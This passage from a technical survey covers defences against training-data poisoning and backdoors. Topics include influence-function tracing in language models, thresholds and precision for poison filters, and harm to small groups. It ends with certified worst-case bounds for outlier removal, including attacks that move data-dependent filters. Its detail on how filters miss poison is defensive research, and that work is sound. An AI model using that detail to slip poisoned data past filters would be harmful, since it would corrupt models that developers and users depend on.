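| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | Not reported | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Simpler clean-label, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked in all eight setups. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better than it in six but fell well short in the last one shown. SPECTRE, which had removed nearly all the poison in its own tests, barely helped in several of these setups.

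Achieving this consistency took a lot of computation, since each setup required training 100,000 models. The method also removed 10% of the data in most setups. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been clean, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

The assumption failed at first in one setup with 5% poison. Each random subset contained half of the data, which included enough poison for the trigger to work fully, so one more poisoned example made no difference. The trigger's strength, as defined above, was therefore almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead restored the signal, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem using the true poison labels, which a defender wouldn't have. A defender also can't conclude from the result that an attack took place, because every dataset has a strongest feature. In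 a clean dataset, the method would delete examples of a natural and useful feature.

### Does attribution work on language models?

Tracing is harder in language models because many different texts can contribute to one output. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to look for the sources of toxic language. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's average influence on a set of toxic completions. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

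Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity, so a high score can reflect what a document shares with almost any text. They corrected for this by subtracting each document's influence on harmless completions, which cancels out whatever supports both toxic and harmless text. They also scored individual tokens, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence, and then trained the model against the selected tokens instead of deleting them. Simple deletion had worked poorly, but toxic language is spread widely through web text, so that result doesn't show that influence functions would miss a few hundred poisoned documents with a shared trigger.

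The choice of approximation makes a large difference. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared methods for finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 conversations, given a separate set of toxic examples for reference. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. LESS, which compares the directions of gradients, scored 0.659. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored 0.152, worse than an ordinary keyword search at 0.292. Comparing texts with a small, general-purpose text encoder scored 0.544 and took about two minutes, against 80 minutes for LESS, so a defender should try the text encoder first.

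A toxic example is easy to recognize by reading it, but for other behavior it is harder to tell whether a high-scoring example contributed to it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Under the Influence* by controlling the training data.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find every training sentence that has it.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on the data without those sentences.
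3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, so that the removed sentences must have made the difference.
4. Compute influence for those questions, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences have the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three approximations of influence functions. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten training examples ranked most influential had the right construction. The best figure was 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figure was 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because the query contains the important word, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the four constructions.

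Most of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question but didn't have the property. For a question about the capital of France, a typical one mentioned Paris but not France. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten contained only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% contained both. Across these groups, 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date, and most of them mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on dividing gradients by their length, which stops large gradients from dominating but creates a smaller bias by giving too much weight to a single mention in a very short text.

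These scores also relied on a comparison that an investigator may not be able to make. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a nearly identical wrong one. Without the wrong answer for comparison, the ranking changed little for facts and two of the constructions, but became much less useful for the other two. A defender can sometimes make a similar comparison, for example between the outputs for the same input with and without the suspected trigger.

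Facts were also hard to remove. The model trained on the first corpus had learned roughly 113 facts, and it still got more than half of them right after retraining without any sentence that mentioned both names in a fact. Poison could be easier to trace, since an attacker's examples often share a phrase that appears nowhere else, but this experiment did not include any poisoned examples. It also used small models and only one training run for each amount of data, and influence scores can change from run to run.

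Different attribution methods often disagree about which examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text encoders or word overlap. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text encoders. Plain gradient products and Hessian-adjusted influence also showed negligible average correlation over the 1,000 documents in each test, even though they aim to measure the same thing.

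Schoenegger and Roth found more agreement when they compared documents in pairs. Within the gradient family, one method's scores could usually predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. They suggest that methods can therefore perform similarly in practice despite the low correlation. However, their test fitted a separate predictor to each output, and each predictor could reverse the order. High accuracy alongside near-zero average correlation suggests that two methods rank documents the same way for some outputs and in nearly the opposite way for others. A defender who deletes the top-ranked documents could therefore be deleting from the wrong end of the list. The only way to be sure is to remove the suspects, retrain, and see whether the bad output disappears, which is the test that influence scores were meant to replace.

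## Setting the removal threshold and measuring a filter

A score only ranks the training examples, so the defender still has to decide how far down the ranking to delete. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares how 12 earlier backdoor detectors handle this. In nine, the user sets the threshold by rule of thumb, from clean data or from an estimate of the poison rate. The other three need no manual threshold but need a clean set. Pal and colleagues consider it almost impossible to choose a threshold without such prior knowledge.

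### Four ways to set the threshold

The simplest rule deletes a fixed share of each class, such as the 5% that Koh and colleagues used. The defender knows in advance how much data the filter will remove, but that share may be far too small for the poisoned class. Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned examples in a 1,000-example class of a 52,000-example dataset. Deleting 5% of every class removes 2,600 examples, but only 50 come from that class, so at least 200 poisoned examples remain. Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with a fixed 5% cut on data that was 20% poisoned. The fixed cut left an attack success rate of 97.6%, while TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data and reduced the rate to 4.0%.

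Another rule sets the fraction of data to remove at a multiple of the poison rate the defender expects. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both use 1.5, which allows for some clean examples with higher scores than the poison. A defender who expects 1% poison then deletes 1.5% of the data, which can include at most half of the poison if the true rate is 3%. If the true rate is zero, every deleted example is clean. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that guessing the rate too high or too low damages the cleaned dataset.

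Knowing the exact poisoning rate doesn't help if the ranking is poor. In a test with 50% poison, Li and colleagues removed the half of the data that a single ranking rated most suspicious. This caught 50.8% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. TraceGuard's full procedure also removed half of the data but caught 92.1%.

A defender with a trusted clean set can choose a false positive rate instead. *De-Pois* (2021) scores trusted examples, along with artificial ones modeled on them, and places the threshold 1.96 standard deviations below their average. For CIFAR-10, the average was −0.5726 and the standard deviation 0.2109, so the threshold was

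$$-0.5726 - 1.96 \times 0.2109 \approx -0.986$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.5% of clean examples fall below this value.

Setting the threshold at a percentile, as Paudice and colleagues did, avoids the bell-curve assumption. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) did this for a detector that screens inputs to a finished language model, but the same procedure works for a training-data filter. It used the 95th percentile of the scores on about 100 harmless inputs, which should have given a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate on other harmless inputs was between 5% and 8%. Errors of this size are normal with 100 examples, because only about five of them lie above the threshold. Calibrating a rate of 0.1% to similar accuracy would take several thousand trusted examples.

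This rule still deletes clean examples when nothing is poisoned. It also requires the trusted examples to resemble the clean part of the suspect data. A filter calibrated to delete 5% of clean film reviews could delete a far larger share of clean legal documents.

The fourth option is to look for a gap in the scores. iTrim, a filter from the regression study, removes points until removing more barely lowers the training loss. The loss dropped so sharply once the poison was gone that stopping thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well across 26 datasets.

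However, a gap can also separate two kinds of clean data. A defender might fit two bell curves to the scores, expecting one to cover the clean examples and the other the poison. Pan and colleagues point out that if poison is rare and the clean scores have several peaks, both curves fit clean examples. The same can happen when there is no poison. ASSET's single-curve threshold is meant to avoid this.

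Pal and colleagues use a score with a natural cutoff at zero, so they don't have to search for a gap. They select the part of an image that seems to contain the trigger and multiply its pixel values by a range of factors. A backdoored model usually keeps predicting the attacker's label as the trigger gets brighter, while its predictions for clean images tend to change. Each factor counts as +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes. The score is the average of these values, and the filter flags images with a positive score. The defender doesn't need clean data or a known poison rate, but can't directly control how many clean images the filter deletes.

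### Why a filter can delete mostly clean examples

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 52,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of the poisoned examples and wrongly removes 5% of the clean ones. It deletes about 238 poisoned examples, leaving about 12, and also deletes about 2,587 clean ones. Only 8.4% of the 2,825 deleted examples are poisoned, because the set contains 207 clean examples for every poisoned one.

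In general, if TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot \text{TPR}}{\varepsilon \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same true positive rate, the filter would delete only 52 clean examples, and precision would rise to 82%. But the defender can't achieve this just by making the removal threshold stricter, because the filter would then miss more poisoned examples. The last row of the table assumes that the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow bell curves with equal spread.

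| Filter | True positive rate | False positive rate | Examples removed | Precision | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | 2,825 | 8.4% | 12 |
| Better scores | 95% | 0.1% | 290 | 82% | 12 |
| Original scores, stricter threshold | 58% | 0.1% | 197 | 74% | 105 |

Precision exceeds one half only if the false positive rate is below roughly the poison rate, which is 0.48% here. In a pretraining corpus, where poison can be thousands of times rarer, the same filter would have far lower precision.

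Many papers summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Under the bell-curve assumption, the original filter has an AUROC of 0.99, even though more than 90% of the examples it deletes are clean.

Low precision is more acceptable for automatic deletion than for human review. Deleting 2,825 examples removes 5.4% of the dataset, which many developers can accept losing. But a reviewer would have to read about 12 flagged examples to find each poisoned one, and a flag would be weak evidence against whoever contributed the example.

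### Residual poison and attack success

The true positive rate alone doesn't show whether a filter stopped the attack, because attacks vary widely in how many remaining poisoned examples they need. Tran and colleagues' backdoor failed with 57 poisoned images left, while gradient matching can succeed with about 40. The examples a filter misses may also be more harmful than average, so a test should measure the attack success rate after retraining.

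A filter can remove most of the poison without stopping the attack. TraceGuard, for example, removed 91.3% of the poison in a test against ToxicTextCLIP but did not stop the attack. Li and colleagues investigated this by retraining on different versions of the data.

| Examples removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| Everything that TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
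| The same number of random clean examples | 94.4% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |

The table suggests that deleting clean examples made the attack stronger, but this is uncertain. TraceGuard removed only about 4% of the clean data, which barely changes the proportion of poison, and each result comes from a single training run.

An attack's success rate can vary widely between training runs. After TraceGuard filtering, the TokenSwap attack succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison but only 6.3% in a later controlled test. A reliable test therefore needs several runs. It should also include a model trained with all the poison removed, because even that model can sometimes give the attacker's answer by chance. For the BadCLIP++ attack, it did so 5.6% of the time, so the 4.2% measured after TraceGuard filtering was as good as perfect removal.

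### Three controls for every test

Every test should compare the filter with random removal. Deleting 10% of the data at random removes about 10% of the poison and 10% of the clean examples, so a useful filter has to remove a larger share of the poison than of the clean examples. *Witches' Brew* (2020) made this comparison for an outlier filter on CIFAR-10. Its figures imply that the filter searched a class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned. Of the 500 images it deleted, 248 were poisoned, compared with an expected 200 for random deletion. Because 40% of the class was poisoned, the filter's precision of about 50% is less impressive than it would be if poison were rare.

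Random removal can also reduce attack success. Li and colleagues found that deleting random examples lowered the success rate of the BadCLIP attack from 67.2% to 57.5%. Without this comparison, a filter that was no better than chance could have appeared to lower the rate by about ten points. TraceGuard removed the same number of examples and lowered the rate to 0.06%.

Testing a filter also requires running it on clean data to measure how much it deletes by mistake. TraceGuard deleted 5–20% of the clean data.

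Finally, the test should cover several poison rates, because a filter that works at one rate can fail at another. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested scores based on an example's nearest neighbors, including local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). At low poison rates, LID tended to be higher for poisoned examples. At 10% poison, its AUROC was 0.0, meaning the poisoned examples all ranked below the clean ones, so a filter that deleted the highest scores would have removed clean examples first.

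TraceGuard's performance was also uneven across poison rates. Against the Concept-Guided Backdoor, it caught all the poisoned examples at a 10% poison rate but only 3.4% of them at 20%. Against TokenSwap at a 25% poison rate, it caught every poisoned example but also removed a third of the clean data.

### What filtering costs rare examples and small groups

Overall accuracy often falls by only a few percentage points after filtering, and not all of that drop comes from deleting clean examples. In Li and colleagues' test with Shadowcast, removing all the poison and keeping every clean example reduced performance on ordinary inputs from 90.2% to 69.5%. Filtering with TraceGuard left performance slightly higher, at 72.0%, so its false positives could not explain the drop. Researchers need this perfect-removal control before they can attribute lost accuracy to the filter.

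A small change in overall accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that a filter may wrongly remove legitimate but unusual examples, and that it is hard to tell which unusual examples are poisoned. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this effect for Yang and colleagues' gradient filter, which can remove rare clean examples along with poison because both can have isolated gradients.

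The experiments used two image datasets. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and its smallest group is water birds on land. CelebA contains faces that the model has to classify as blond or not blond, and its smallest group is blond men. In both datasets, the filter removed the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, so by the time it had removed most of the poison, it had also removed most of that group.

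Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the effect on the model by comparing the normal filter with a version that never removed examples from small groups. The table shows overall accuracy and accuracy on whichever group the model classified worst.

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, small groups protected | Worst group, normal filter | Overall, small groups protected | Overall, normal filter |
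|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

On CelebA, the normal filter lowered accuracy on the worst group by 14.3 percentage points, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. The differences on Waterbirds are less certain, because each figure is the average of three runs that varied by several points. Protecting the small groups barely changed the attack success rate in any of the four tests, so deleting their examples gave the defender no clear security benefit. However, the protected version required a group label for each example.

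A filter can also remove more clean data from some sources than from others. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on a clean mixture of four equal-sized sources, it removed 41.4% of one source and 5.7% of another.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect filters that use a trusted set, such as ASSET and confusion training, to remove rare clean examples too, because a small random sample is unlikely to include enough of them. A trusted set with equal numbers from each group might help, but it is difficult to collect and check. They did not test either prediction.

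Some training methods help small groups by giving extra weight to hard examples, but these methods can also amplify poison. On CelebA, a backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time with one such method, compared with 0.3% when poison got no extra weight. Adding the gradient filter didn't solve the problem, because a strict filter removed too much of the small groups and a lenient one left enough poison for the training method to amplify. *FR-Train* (2020) also found that filtering the data before applying fairness methods sometimes reduced both accuracy and fairness.

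*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes searching for outliers separately within each group of each class, so that the filter doesn't compare a small group with the majority. The defender removes the outliers from one group at a time, retrains the model and checks its performance on clean validation data. This helps locate the group that contains the most poison and avoids deleting clean examples from the others. The method requires group labels, and a very small group may contain too few examples to tell which are outliers.

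### Checklist for reading a detection table

1. **Counts.** Convert the rates into numbers of poisoned and clean examples, using the size of your own dataset and a plausible poison rate. Check whether the reported rates cover the whole dataset or only the attacked class.
2. **Threshold.** Find out what information set it. If the researchers used the true poison rate or tuned the threshold on known poison, expect worse results in practice.
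3. **AUROC.** If the paper reports only AUROC, look for the true positive rate at a false positive rate you could afford.
4. **Random removal.** Compare the true positive rate with the share of data removed. If they are about equal, the filter did no better than chance.
5. **Retraining.** Look for the number of poisoned examples left and the attack success rate after retraining, with several runs and a comparison model trained without any poison.
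6. **Clean data.** Check how much the filter removes when there is no poison.
7. **Poison rates.** Find the lowest and highest rates at which the filter works with the same settings.
8. **Small groups.** Look for accuracy and removal rates by class, group and data source.
9. **The attacker's knowledge.** Check whether the attacker knew about the filter. If not, the results may not hold against one who does.

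## Computing a worst-case bound for outlier removal

A filter that passes tests against some attacks may still fail against others. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the trained model's loss on new, clean inputs that holds for every attack of a given size. In their setup, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones, and knows the clean data, the filter and the training method. The defender removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

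The calculation is much easier for a *fixed* filter, whose feasible set stays the same whatever the attacker adds. Examples include a filter that keeps only documents made up of approved words, an oracle filter, and a filter that the defender fits to a trusted clean set. A *data-dependent* filter computes its feasible set from the mixed data, so the attacker can change that set. The derivation below assumes a fixed filter with feasible set $F$.

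### From test loss to training loss

Finding the worst attack directly would mean retraining the model on every possible set of poisoned examples. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by replacing the test loss with a quantity that is easier to maximize.

1. Replace the loss on new inputs with the average loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation, and it fails if the model overfits.
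2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that passed the filter. This is a true inequality, because a loss is never negative and adding more of it can only raise the total.
3. Assume the defender trains on all the clean data, including the clean examples that the filter would delete. This is an approximation, and it fails if the filter deletes examples the model needs.

The result is the *minimax loss*, the highest total that an attacker can force on a defender who then trains as well as possible:

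$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \left[ L_c(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $L_c(\theta)$ is the average loss of the model $\theta$ on the clean training data.

A defender can control overfitting by limiting the size of the model's weights. If the weights have length at most $\rho$ and the inputs have length at most $R$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the clean training loss and the test loss differ by at most

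$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

For $\rho R = 1$ and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.03 for MNIST-1-7 (13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens) and about 0.08 for Dogfish (1,800 images). Both values are ten times larger if $\rho R = 10$. The published limits omit this term, so they rely on the real difference being small.

The assumption about deleted clean data is safest when the filter deletes little. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate their filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which delete a lot of it. If the deleted 30% includes most of a rare group, the real model will do worse on that group than the calculation assumes. Koh and colleagues also point out that an attacker might place poison so that the filter deletes especially useful clean examples, which is possible only with a data-dependent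 filter.

### The bound and a worked example

To bound $M$, choose any comparison model $\theta$. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the total for $\theta$. The attacker can raise the total for $\theta$ most by placing every poisoned example at the one feasible point where $\theta$ has the highest loss. No attack can therefore push $M$ above

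$$U(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Suppose the comparison model has a clean loss of 0.05, its worst loss anywhere in the feasible set is 3, and the attacker adds 3% poison. Then

$$U(\theta) = 0.05 + 0.03 \times 3 = 0.14$$

This number also limits the error rate. Steinhardt and colleagues use the *hinge loss* of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it is

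$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\ 1 - y\langle\theta, x\rangle)$$

The model misclassifies an example when $y\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is negative, and the loss is then more than 1. If the average loss is at most 0.14, the model can misclassify at most 14% of the examples.

The filter affects the bound only through the worst feasible loss. Without a filter or some natural limit on the inputs, both that loss and the bound would be infinite for any useful model. The poison rate multiplies that loss, so the same model with 10% poison has a bound of 0.35.

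Every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid limit, and the defender wants the lowest. Suppose the data has a single feature, with all clean positive examples at 2 and all clean negative examples at −2. The filter accepts any example within 4 of its class average, so an attacker can place an example labeled positive at −2. The model $\theta = 1$ has no clean loss and a worst feasible loss of $1 + 2 = 3$, which gives a limit of 0.09 at 3% poison. The model $\theta = 0.5$ also has no clean loss, but its worst feasible loss is 2, so the limit falls to 0.06.

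That is the best bound available in this example, but it is still too pessimistic. At this poison rate, the clean examples always outweigh the poisoned ones in training, and the trained model classifies every clean example correctly. The entire 0.06 is loss on the poisoned examples. Adding the poison's loss in the second step of the derivation makes the bound computable, but it also makes the bound loose whenever the model does not fit the poison.

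### The algorithm that finds the bound and an attack

Steinhardt and colleagues use a loop to search for the best comparison model and build an attack at the same time. The loop starts with $\theta = 0$, an empty attack, a running total $z = 0$ and a scaling factor $\lambda = 1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

1. Find the feasible example $(x, y)$ on which the current model has the highest loss, and add it to the attack.
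2. Compute $U(\theta)$ from that loss, and keep the lowest value found so far as $U^*$.
3. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$, which shows how to reduce the loss on the clean data and on the new poisoned example together.
4. Subtract $g$ from $z$, raise $\lambda$ to $\lVert z\rVert_2/\rho$ if it is lower than that, and set $\theta = z/\lambda$. This updates the model and keeps its weights within length $\rho$.
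5. Repeat until the attack contains $\varepsilon n$ examples.

The model $\theta = 0$ has a hinge loss of 1 on every example, so with 3% poison the first limit is 1.03, which is too high to be useful. The limit falls as the loop finds models that fit the clean data and don't have a very high loss anywhere in the feasible set. For an SVM with the sphere and slab filters, finding the worst example is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimization problem. The defender solves it once for each label and takes the result with the higher loss.

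Training a model $\tilde\theta$ on the clean data plus the finished attack gives a total loss that an attacker can definitely achieve. The minimax loss therefore lies between two known numbers:

$$L_c(\tilde\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell(\tilde\theta; x, y)\ \le\ M\ \le\ U^*$$

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap is at most the algorithm's average *regret*. Regret is how much more loss the changing sequence of models had than the best single model would have had on the same poisoned examples. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. On MNIST-1-7, the algorithm runs about 3,900 steps at 30% poison and 390 at 3%, so the guaranteed maximum gap is roughly three times wider at the lower rate. A defender can run extra steps to lower $U^*$, since every model the loop visits gives a valid limit.

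If $U^*$ is low, the defender can stop, because the bound holds no matter how weak the attack was. If $U^*$ is high and the gap is small, a better search will not lower the bound much. The defender should then check the attacked model's error on clean test data. High error shows that the filter fails, while low error means that the model did not fit the poison, as in the one-feature example. If $U^*$ is high and the gap is wide, the defender can't tell whether the bound is loose or the attack is poor.

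### Results with an oracle filter

The first experiments, from 2017, combined the sphere and slab filters and gave them the true class averages. The highest errors below come from the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues ran.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Error without poison | Highest error under attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 10% |
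| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | Cannot be below 23% |

On the two image datasets, the attack's total loss matched the upper bound. Except at low poison rates, the model fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly, so nearly all of that loss was on clean data. Two simpler attacks did much worse. One copied clean examples with the opposite label, and the other adjusted the poison by gradient descent but seemed to get stuck. A defender who tested only these two would have underestimated the worst case.

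Text made both the upper bound and the attack harder to compute. Word counts in a poisoned text must be whole numbers, which turns the search for the worst example into an integer program that can take very long to solve. Allowing fractional counts keeps the upper bound valid, because it only enlarges the feasible set, but the resulting attack doesn't match any real text. For Enron, the researchers used a solver to find approximate whole-number answers. IMDB was too large even for that, so they rounded the fractional counts at random. The gap between the upper bound and the attack was wide on both datasets, and neither received a useful certificate. On IMDB, however, the attack alone showed that the filter fails.

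The limits cover only the average error. A limit of 7% on the 2,163 test images of MNIST-1-7 allows about 150 mistakes, and an attacker may care about only one of them. A backdoor could also work every time without affecting the limit, because the limit is calculated on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger.

### Why some datasets resist attack

A later bound helps explain the difference between the image and text datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, use the model trained on clean data as the comparison model, so no search is necessary. If that model has weights $w_c$ and clean loss $L_c$, the error under the best possible attack is at most

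$$L_c + \varepsilon\,\ell_M(S), \qquad S = \max_{F} w_c^\top x - \min_{F} w_c^\top x$$

$S$ is the width of the feasible set in the direction the model uses to separate the classes, and $\ell_M(S)$ is $1 + S$ for the hinge loss without its regularization term. A width of 2, a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison give the same bound of 0.14 as before. The bound is low when the classes are far apart relative to their spread, which keeps $L_c$ small, and when the feasible set is narrow.

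Suya and colleagues measured both properties on several datasets and attacked an SVM with no filter. In the table, separation is the distance between the class averages along $w_c$.

| Dataset | Separation divided by spread within classes | Separation divided by width of feasible set | Rise in error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 points |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 points |
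| Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 points |

High accuracy on clean data did not predict resistance to poisoning. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary lowered the error without poison to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

These measurements also suggest why outlier removal helped so little on Enron. Adding the sphere and slab filters raised the ratio of separation to width from 0.01 to 0.11, but the ratio of separation to spread stayed at about 1.18, and the error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. Filters can narrow the feasible set, but they don't move the classes apart, which requires better features. Suya and colleagues caution that their experiments mostly show a correlation, although in an early test on MNIST-1-7, changing one property at a time gradually changed the dataset's vulnerability.

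### When the attacker can move the filter

With a data-dependent filter, the worst attack no longer consists of copies of a single example. Some poisoned examples can have no loss at all and still help the attacker, because they pull the class average toward a place where other, more harmful examples can pass. The calculation therefore has to consider the whole poisoned set at once:

$$\tilde{U}(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

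Here $\pi$ describes how the attacker spreads the poison over different points, all of which must pass the filter that results from $\pi$ itself.

This maximization is usually very hard, but Steinhardt and colleagues found a shortcut for two-class SVMs with the sphere and slab filters. The worst attack needs at most four distinct points, one with positive loss and one with zero loss in each class. The filter's constraints depend only on the dot products between these four points, the two clean class averages and the model, so a solver can work with a 7-by-7 table of dot products even if the data have thousands of features. The researchers still had to choose how much poison to put at each point, so they tried many random divisions and kept the most harmful one.

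The result is less reliable than the bound for a fixed filter. Random trials can miss the worst division of the poison. The proof that the attack approaches the bound also no longer holds, because mixing two attacks that each pass the filter can produce one that doesn't.

At poison rates up to 5%, the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, which would limit the error to about 12%. At 30%, the attack that rotates the slab raised the test loss from 0.03 to 0.69 on MNIST-1-7 and from 0.05 to 0.59 on Dogfish. These losses correspond to the errors of 40% and 22% mentioned earlier. The limits of 7% and 10% were correct but applied only to the oracle filter.

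A defender who computes the averages from a trusted clean set can go back to the simpler calculation. The feasible set is then fixed, even if the averages are slightly wrong, and $U(\theta)$ applies to the filter the defender will actually use.

Computing $L_c$ requires the clean training data, which a defender whose data may be poisoned doesn't have, so the method does not certify a deployed model. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to assess filters at the design stage, using datasets known to be clean.

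### Why the proof stops short of deep networks

The bound assumes that training finds the model with the lowest total loss. This is realistic if the loss is *convex* in the model's parameters, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also the lowest point overall, so training can't get stuck at a worse one. The hinge loss of a linear model is convex.

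The loss of a deep network isn't convex, and training may settle in a poor local minimum. Suppose a comparison network has $U(\theta) = 0.14$. Then some network has a total loss of at most 0.14 whatever poison the attacker adds, but the poison might lead training to a different network with a loss of 0.6, which the certificate wouldn't cover. Koh and colleagues add that a single poisoned example could cause such a failure, and that an attack on a neural network might work with one random seed and fail with another.

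The algorithm also has to find the feasible example with the highest loss. For a linear model, this means maximizing a linear function, which is often easy. For a deep network, the loss can have many local maxima over the feasible set, and a search that misses the global maximum returns a value too low to be a valid upper bound.

A defender can still use the method on a linear classifier that takes its inputs from a frozen network. The Dogfish experiment used 2,048 internal features from an image network. The calculation lets the attacker choose any feature values that pass the filter, including values that no real picture would produce, so the bound can overstate the damage a real attack could do. But the certificate covers only the final classifier, and it holds only if nobody has poisoned the network that computes the features.

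### Later guarantees

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proved a guarantee for a filter that computes its scores from a mix of clean and poisoned data. To do much harm, poisoned examples have to push the model's parameters strongly in a common direction, which increases the spread of the gradients in that direction. The filter therefore applies the spectral signatures formula to gradients instead of internal features.

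1. Train a model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example, and score it with that formula.
3. Stop if the total of the scores is within a limit based on the expected spread of clean gradients.
4. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

The theorem assumes that clean gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, whatever the model's parameters, and that their average is close to its true value. With probability at least 90%, the filter then produces a model where the slope of the true loss is at most $\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, where $\gamma$ is the training method's tolerance. The number of features does not appear in this limit, whereas extra features can greatly weaken a sphere filter. The theorem also covers an attacker who replaces clean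 examples, which the calculation by Steinhardt and colleagues does not.

For a convex loss, a small slope implies that the model is nearly as good as the best one. If the parameters lie within a radius $r$, the excess loss is $O((\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \gamma)r)$, so cutting the poison rate to a quarter halves the part of the bound that depends on poison. The theorem also holds for non-convex losses, but a small slope then means only that training has reached a nearly flat place, which may be a bad local minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the failure that prevents the minimax bound from covering deep networks.

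The notation $O(\cdot)$ also hides constants, so the theorem does not give a percentage for a particular dataset. The evidence on real data comes from testing Sever against attacks. With 1% poison in the Enron emails, a classifier trained with Sever had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives tested and 3% without poison. A stronger attack could raise Sever's error above 7.4%.

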